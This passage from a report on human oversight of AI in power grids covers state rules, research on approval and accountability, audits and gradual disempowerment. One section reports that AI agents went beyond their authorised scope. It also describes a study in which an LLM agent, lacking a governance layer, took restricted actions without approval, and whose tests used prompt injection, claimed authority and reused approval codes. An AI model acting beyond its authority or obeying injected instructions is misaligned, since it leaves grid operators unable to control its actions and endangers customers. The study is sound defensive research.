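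An inventory is a sensible start, since a regulator cannot supervise systems it does not know about, and RAND had recommended mandatory reports of this kind. But a utility could list "machine learning for outage modelling" without saying whether the results go to an engineer or trigger a switch automatically. The commission is also unlikely to learn much about dispatch from the order, because New York's grid operator, NYISO, runs the dispatch software and answers mainly to FERC rather than to the state.

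In October 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and the state's consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to open a review of utilities' AI use. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols that govern its use. They also ask about outside suppliers and AI in meters, operations systems and power-plant maintenance.

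WSHU at one point describes the review as covering the regulator's own use of AI, but Tong's statement is about "our utilities", and Keller (2026), in Law360, also describes a review of whether AI helps manage electric, gas and water systems across the state. The petition cites public statements by the utility groups Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. It is a request, so it imposes no duty on any utility unless the regulator acts on it.

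Asking a utility about its "level of human oversight" is better than asking whether it uses AI, but the utility can still give a vague answer such as "human in the loop". The regulator would learn more by asking how many recommendations each person receives in an hour, how long they have to respond, how often they reject one and what happens if they do nothing.

### California's attempt to require approval

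A Californian bill went furthest towards making human approval a legal duty. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) contains successive versions of the text, which became more permissive. The earliest stated an intention to prohibit AI from making or carrying out a plan on critical infrastructure. Read literally, that would have ruled out even a proposed pumping schedule. Later versions allowed AI to propose plans but required a person to monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action "before execution".

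Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, described its human oversight requirement as "putting a human in the loop" in the California State Senate's *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The version of 17 July 2025 then allowed an agency to review the system's actions periodically, instead of approving them in advance, if its own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". Real-time monitoring would remain compulsory, but the bill did not specify that the person monitoring must be able to stop the system.

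If a state agency used AI to adjust its pumps every five minutes and each approval took two minutes, the 288 daily approvals would take 576 minutes, or 40% of the day at a desk staffed around the clock. The bill gave no test for deciding whether that is substantially disruptive, so an agency keen to automate could decide that it is, even if a more cautious agency with identical pumps decided otherwise.

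An earlier version would also have required reports of serious AI failures, some within four hours, but the July 2025 version dropped this duty. Each report would have included, if known, whether human oversight had helped to detect or prevent the incident. The reports could have provided some of the evidence missing from studies of control-room operators, although they would have covered failures rather than errors that people caught in time.

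An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, six weeks after the bill's deadline for agencies to comply. The bill would have applied only to state agencies, probably including California's Department of Water Resources, which runs dams and aqueducts. It would not have covered private utilities, and it probably would not have covered CAISO, which is a non-profit corporation.

### Rules and advice compared

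| Rule or document | Is it binding? | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001, NERC | Yes | Control-room operators can approve or refuse planned outages of monitoring and control equipment; automatic actions need no approval |
| PER-003, NERC | Yes | A certified operator fills each real-time position |
| PER-005, NERC | Yes | Operators train for the real-time tasks their company lists |
| White paper on AI, NERC, 2024 | No | The operator has the final input on AI-generated actions |
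| Guidance on industrial control, CISA and ASD's ACSC | No | Companies limit AI control without a human in the loop and prepare to run without AI |
| Infrastructure profile, Sheh and Stanley | No; planned | Not settled; the examples range from alerting supervisors to human-in-the-loop oversight |
| New York's order, WXXI News | Yes, for the state's utilities | Utilities report their use of AI twice a year |
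| Connecticut's petition, WSHU | No; a request to the regulator | Utilities would disclose the level of human oversight |
| SB 833 in California, CalMatters | No; held in committee | State agencies would approve AI actions beforehand, or review them periodically if approval was too disruptive |

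## Must a person approve each decision, or are limits and audits enough?

Researchers disagree about requiring approval, and successive versions of the California bill also differ on it. Approval is worth the delay when a decision is unusual, hard to undo or likely to determine who goes without energy or other resources, and when someone has time to think about it. For the thousands of routine adjustments a grid needs each day, tested limits, a working fallback and regular audits protect people better than hurried approval. But even if each delegation is sensible, a company can end up with nobody able to take over those decisions again.

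### What approval is meant to secure

When a control-room operator approves a plan, a named person can explain it and answer for it. Without that person, the supplier, the programmers and the managers can blame one another. The operator can also refuse the plan. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that officials use discretion when they apply laws, and that members of the security forces can question or refuse orders. An operator can likewise refuse an improper order to cut off a district, whereas a program would carry it out.

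People can also notice that a rule no longer serves its purpose. During the Texas storm of 2021, commissioners suspended a price formula that was about to harm the customers it was meant to protect. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the same tension in courts and welfare offices, where officials have to treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, and also respond to individual circumstances, which requires discretion. No calculation gives the right balance between these demands. However, the Texas commissioners were changing a rule and had hours to think about it, whereas an operator who has two minutes to accept a plan has much less opportunity for that kind of judgement.

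The third argument is that human approval gives decisions public legitimacy. Green cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than humans' decisions. A family whose heating is cut off might accept this more easily if a person made the choice. But the operator who orders the cut usually follows a list that other people wrote, and she knows nothing about the family. Her approval adds little legitimacy to a priority order that the public has never seen.

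### Can approval excuse a bad system?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, which is close to what this report calls approval. Some documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that officials be free to depart from the output. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information.

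He finds little evidence that any of this works. A person can satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions just by clicking a button. Letting people override the software often makes results worse. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, rejected recommendations to release defendants and so kept more people in jail. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations have sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias has persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

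Whether overriding helps on a grid depends partly on what the operator does instead. Let *c* be the number of bad plans she rejects, *w* the number of sound plans she rejects by mistake, and *q* the probability that her own plan is sound. Her overrides reduce the number of bad plans that take effect only if:

*cq* > *w*(1 − *q*)

Suppose the software produces 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad. The operator rejects 20 of the bad ones, and she replaces every plan she rejects with her own, which is sound 80% of the time. If she also rejects 40 sound plans, the number of bad plans falls from 50 to 42. If she rejects 100 sound plans, it rises to 54. Her review increases the number of bad plans if she rejects more than four sound plans for every bad one she catches. For a less experienced colleague whose own plans are sound half the time, the limit is one.

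Green's more serious criticism is that a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by influencing them, and judges have no reason to use a score that makes no difference. A grid company that says its software "only advises" has the same problem. The advice is useful because operators sometimes follow a plan they would not have found, so the company still has to show that the advice is good.

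Green also applies this reasoning to override rates. Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. He replies that a system needing frequent correction should be improved or withdrawn. That seems right for a grid, where a target for disagreement would reward operators for rejecting sound plans.

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. Control rooms differ from these because operators get feedback that helps them learn when to trust a tool. They can simulate a switching plan before accepting it and watch the line loading afterwards, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence is a good reason to test whether approval works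 before relying on it, but it does not show that approval fails everywhere.

Green proposes a two-stage procedure instead of assuming that oversight works. An agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human checks are effective. It could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to review the justification and a democratic process had approved it. For a private grid company, an energy regulator could run this procedure. The company would first have to measure how often its operators catch planted faults, which the control-room studies described earlier did not do. Without that evidence, it could not present operator approval as a proven safeguard.

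### Who takes the blame?

In a 2019 article on human-robot interaction, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest to a failed system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape while an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. Many early accounts stressed operator error, although the design of the control room had misled the operators.

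Approval can put an operator in this position if she has to sign off more recommendations than she can check. Green similarly complains that in government, oversight rules shift accountability from the leaders who design a system to front-line staff with little power over it.

Removing the approval step would not settle who is responsible. A customer harmed by an unattended system might find nobody to hold to account, as supporters of approval fear. Holding the company liable may address both this worry and the worry that the operator will absorb the blame. The Wivenhoe lawsuit, for example, was directed at the engineers' employers. A company can be liable for its software whether or not an employee approved the action.

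### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a middle position in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep control but disagreed about what that meant. Neither of the two conditions the philosophers set for such control requires a person to approve each action.

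They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts change so that people would have reason to act differently, the system should act differently too. The second condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace an action back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

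A protective relay can meet both conditions even though it acts in a tenth of a second. It disconnects a line when there is a fault and not otherwise, and an engineer who understands the device chose its threshold. The automatic load shedding in Spain in 2025 did less well on tracking, because people wanted it to keep the grid running but it could not respond to high voltage. The locked thermostats in Colorado tracked the utility's reason for reducing demand, but not a resident's medical reason for keeping a room cool.

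Conversely, approval does not guarantee control in this sense. If an operator approves a plan that neither she nor anyone else at the company understands, tracing still fails.

The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. In a shortage, two districts may each have a good reason to keep their power, and a system cannot respond fully to both. Someone has to decide which reasons count, but the tracking condition includes no rule for choosing that person. Green notes that the phrase also remains imprecise in the weapons debate. For a grid company, the account is most useful as two questions to ask before automating a task: which changes in circumstances should alter the software's behaviour, and who understands the software well enough to answer for it?

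### Limits, fallback and drills

Gaube and colleagues distinguish forms of effective oversight by how much they demand of people. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. Error detection is harder, because the person has to recognise a wrong output while the system appears to be working. If a person must approve each plan, they have to check every one for errors. A system with firm limits and a good fallback can rely more on handover.

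The limits have to be tight enough to give people time to take over. Suppose software controls a fleet of batteries and can change its total output by at most *r* megawatts a minute. If staff need *T* minutes to notice a fault and stop the software, the error can grow to *rT* megawatts. With *R* megawatts of reserve to cover it, the limit must satisfy:

*r* ≤ *R* / *T*

With 300 MW of reserve and five minutes to react, the fleet's power may change by at most 60 MW a minute. If only one person is on duty at night and might need ten minutes, the limit falls to 30 MW a minute. A company that reduces its staff should therefore lower the software's limit. A separate controller should enforce the limit, as with the battery fleet discussed under the AI Act.

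Limits protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen. They may also permit unfair results. Software could cut off power to the same district in every shortage without exceeding the capacity of any line, so sharing the cuts fairly among districts would require a separate limit.

When software reaches a limit or fails, something else has to take over. DeepMind's cooling system could return to conventional rules at any time. For balancing energy, the fallback might be a simple program or staff who buy the energy themselves. Staff can do that only if they still know how, so a company should switch the software off for planned periods in quiet conditions and rehearse storms in a simulator. These drills would also measure *T*. If operators take eight minutes to regain control when the company assumed five, the limit is too loose.

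### A layer that blocks the action

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their authorised scope. Telling an agent to ask first may therefore be weaker protection than using separate software to block unapproved actions.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested such software for control rooms. An operator types a question, and a language model chooses from nine tools that retrieve data, run simulations or start forecasts on a simplified copy of the Greek transmission grid. The model cannot run a tool itself. It submits a request to a "governance layer", which enforces four rules:

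- Only tools on an approved list may run.
- The model may take only a fixed number of steps, normally five.
- An action with side effects needs the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results must come from the grid software or from the request itself.

The layer enforces the approval rule by issuing a code that works once, expires after five minutes by default and is valid only for the exact tool and inputs the model proposed. An agent therefore cannot get approval for one action and then carry out another. The layer enforces the rule on numbers by giving each result a label. The model uses these labels in its answer, and the layer fills in the values, units and times. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

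The researchers wrote 118 tasks. Some involved missing data or failing services, and 14 were attacks. In some attacks, the user claimed special authority or tried to reuse an old approval code. In another, the grid data contained hidden instructions. The researchers ran every task three times with each of four language models (Mistral-Nemo, gpt-oss, Qwen2.5 and Command-R), for a total of 1,416 runs. The four rules held in every run. Checking a request took 12 to 16 milliseconds, while the language model took about two seconds.

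They then removed one part at a time, using Mistral-Nemo for the versions with a language model. Each column covers 354 runs.

| | Complete system | Language model without the layer | Layer with a simple rule-based program instead of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved side effect | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers the data supported | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

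Without the layer, the language model carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that called for approval, so the restraint came from the layer. The rule-based program followed every rule but could interpret fewer requests than the language model.

This is strong evidence that software can enforce an approval requirement, but it is of little use in judging whether people approve wisely, because the test program played the operator and consented automatically. In a longer series of 590 runs with Mistral-Nemo, three of 60 ordinary approval requests named only one power line when the task had named two. The approval rule still held, because the layer waited for consent to the request as written, but a real operator would have had to notice the missing line.

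Even a genuine number may not answer the question. In one run, the model was asked about total demand and gave a forecast of generation. The answer displayed its source, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test in a simulated control room whether operators catch such mistakes.

The stakes in the experiment were also low. The actions that needed approval were a simulated line failure and two forecasting runs, and none of the nine tools could operate equipment on a real grid. The researchers assumed that nobody would attack the layer. They published the code, so other grid companies can repeat the tests on their own networks.

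### Releasing authority in stages

A company can move from approval to autonomy in stages. Swissgrid ran a trial, then used its software as decision support, and later let it act. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* suggests a principle for such steps. The authority a company gives an AI agent should match the company's ability to test, contain and supervise the agent and trace its actions. Giving the agent more authority than that is dangerous, but giving it less causes pointless delay. The principle is a hypothesis from 18 interviews about software engineering, and nobody has yet tested it on a grid.

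Statistics can help to decide when a stage has lasted long enough. If software completes *n* actions without an error, its true success rate is, with 95% confidence, at least:

0.05^(1/*n*)

Mylonas and colleagues use this formula for their results. After 300 actions without a fault the figure is 99%, and after 3,000 it is 99.9%. Software that makes 720 recommendations a day would reach 3,000 in just over four days. But the formula assumes that the actions are independent and that future conditions resemble those in the trial, and four calm days in May are weak evidence of how the software would perform in a winter storm. A company could therefore let the software act alone in ordinary weather and still require approval in conditions it has rarely met. Swissgrid's new pricing rule would have been a good reason to go back a stage until the forecasting model had again been shown to be reliable.

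Stages also make it easier to abandon a tool that isn't useful. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide to AI readiness for utilities, cites cross-industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments.

### What should an audit examine?

Auditors can check a random sample of actions instead of reading every one. If 1% of a system's actions are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad action. Checking the sample at five minutes per action takes 25 hours, and auditors can do it without the time pressure of a storm. A random sample would probably miss a rare but catastrophic error, so auditors should also examine every emergency and every case in which the software reached a limit.

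Auditors need more than a list of commands. In California, operators' changes to the demand forecast affected dispatch far more often than direct overrides did. A useful log therefore records the inputs, objective and limits, who changed them, and the result. Outside auditors are particularly important when the company's own managers chose the software, because those managers have a reason to find that it works. Even a good audit cannot undo a flood or a death, so it cannot replace prior approval for decisions that could cause one.

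Energy organisations are beginning to develop common methods. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from the British energy regulator Ofgem, cites an independent review of AI in electricity networks that called for clear accountability, "proportionate assurance" and effective oversight. EPRI is developing SAFERai.power, a set of tools to assess the operational risks of AI before utilities use it, and warns that without a shared framework, every company would have to invent its own.

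The most detailed proposal for North America is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which Suhail Ahmad Rana published as a preprint in April 2026. In *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, Rana describes 111 controls in 11 areas of risk. Each control is a specific safeguard that a company can adopt and an auditor can check. The framework would supplement NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards (CIP), and it links the controls to those standards and four other frameworks.

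According to Rana, no mandatory standard covers tampering with models, their resistance to attacks, their loss of accuracy as conditions change, or the influence of their output on operators. The last gap is the most relevant to approval, because operators can accept whatever the software recommends even when it is perfectly protected against hackers. Rana sells advice on AI governance, and his description of the framework gives no results from a utility that has used it. A checklist of 111 items could also become a formality if auditors only confirm that each document exists.

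### Can many sensible delegations add up to a loss of control?

Suppose operators make 100 kinds of decision. Each year, the company automates a fifth of those the operators still make, always choosing the ones that software handles best. After ten years, operators make about 11 of them. Each step may have been justified, because the company compared software and people on the task being automated. But it never counted what the operators would forget, or how much harder it would become to return the already automated decisions to people.

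Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about society as a whole. They claim that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need workers who can strike and officials who can refuse. If AI replaces the work, that second source of influence weakens, even if every AI system does what its designers intended. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies that keep strict human oversight would lose business to those that do not.

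Energy offers a partial test of the argument:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from energy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People hand decisions to software that performs better or saves effort | Swissgrid's balancing energy; Google's cooling plants | Documented |
| People lose the skills to take the decisions back | Bainbridge's argument; no measurements of grid operators | Plausible but unmeasured |
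| Companies that keep oversight lose to those that remove it | Possible among battery traders; grid operators have no direct rivals | Conjecture |
| AI outbids people for scarce energy | Data centres have requested huge connections in Texas, but nobody has shown that they displace households | Conjecture, apart from the growth in requests |
| Institutions stop responding to people | Texas legislators put homes ahead of some new data centres in 2025 | Conjecture, with some evidence against it |

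Only the first step is documented, and it is the least harmful. The argument from competition is much weaker for a grid operator than for a software company, because customers cannot move to a rival grid. A regulator can let the operator recover the cost of extra control-room staff through its charges, so keeping them need not put the company at a disadvantage. Regulators and owners still press the operator to cut costs, but they can change their minds.

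*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios including this one, notes that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Energy systems do suffer interruptions. Large blackouts bring inquiries, which have led to binding standards and better training. But a slow loss of skill might attract less attention, and a company might not discover it until the software failed.

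Regulators could reverse much of what has happened so far by withdrawing permission for software to act alone, setting a minimum number of qualified staff or requiring regular manual operation. Public ownership gives a government more direct control, since it can tell a company to keep people involved even if that costs more. But a publicly owned company does not necessarily keep them involved. TenneT, which the Dutch state owns, is pursuing the same kinds of tools as other grid operators.

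Kulveit and colleagues would add that such remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government takes over the grid to protect people from the software's owners, people depend more on the government, which may be handing its own work to AI. They also admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process they describe. This is a reason to divide control of energy systems among a company, a regulator, the courts and a legislature, so that each can correct the others.

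To take a decision back from software, a company also needs staff who still know how to do the work, a fallback that functions, and a supplier contract that allows it to switch the software off. A regulator could ask companies for an annual list of the decisions they have handed to software, with the date staff last made each one themselves. New York's twice-yearly reports on AI could include this list with little extra work. If nobody has made a decision by hand for five years, staff should practise making it before the company automates another.

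### Matching the arrangement to the decision

The fastest decisions in the table happen too quickly for a person to approve each one. If one of them affects who goes without, officials have to make that public choice earlier, when they set the rule.

| Decision | Time available | Can people reverse it? | How new is the situation? | Effect on who gets what | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
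| Disconnecting a faulty line | A fraction of a second | Usually, within seconds or hours | Rarely new | Small and local | Automatic action at a tested threshold; engineers review it afterwards |
| Automatic load shedding | Around a second | Supply returns, but some harm may remain | Often new | Large | Automatic action in a publicly agreed order; tests against different kinds of failure |
| Buying balancing energy | Minutes | Mostly, at a cost | Routine until market rules or weather change | Mainly affects costs | Software acts within limits; operators can stop it; sampled audits and manual drills |
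| Choosing tomorrow's switching plan | Hours | Usually | Varies with the weather | Usually small | An operator chooses between tested options |
| Rotating power cuts in a long shortage | Minutes to hours | Not the harm from cold or lost medical equipment | Often new | Very large | Operators order the cuts under public rules, with a maximum outage for each home |
| Releasing water before a storm | Hours to days | No | Varies from storm to storm | Large | An engineer approves each release; public agencies set the acceptable flood risk |
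| Restoring a grid after a blackout | Hours | A failed step can black out an area again | Almost always new | Large | Operators direct each step; relays protect equipment; regular joint drills |
| Changing the software's objective or limits | Days to months | Yes, but not the harm done in the meantime | Varies | Potentially very large | Named people approve the change after review, in public if it affects who goes without |
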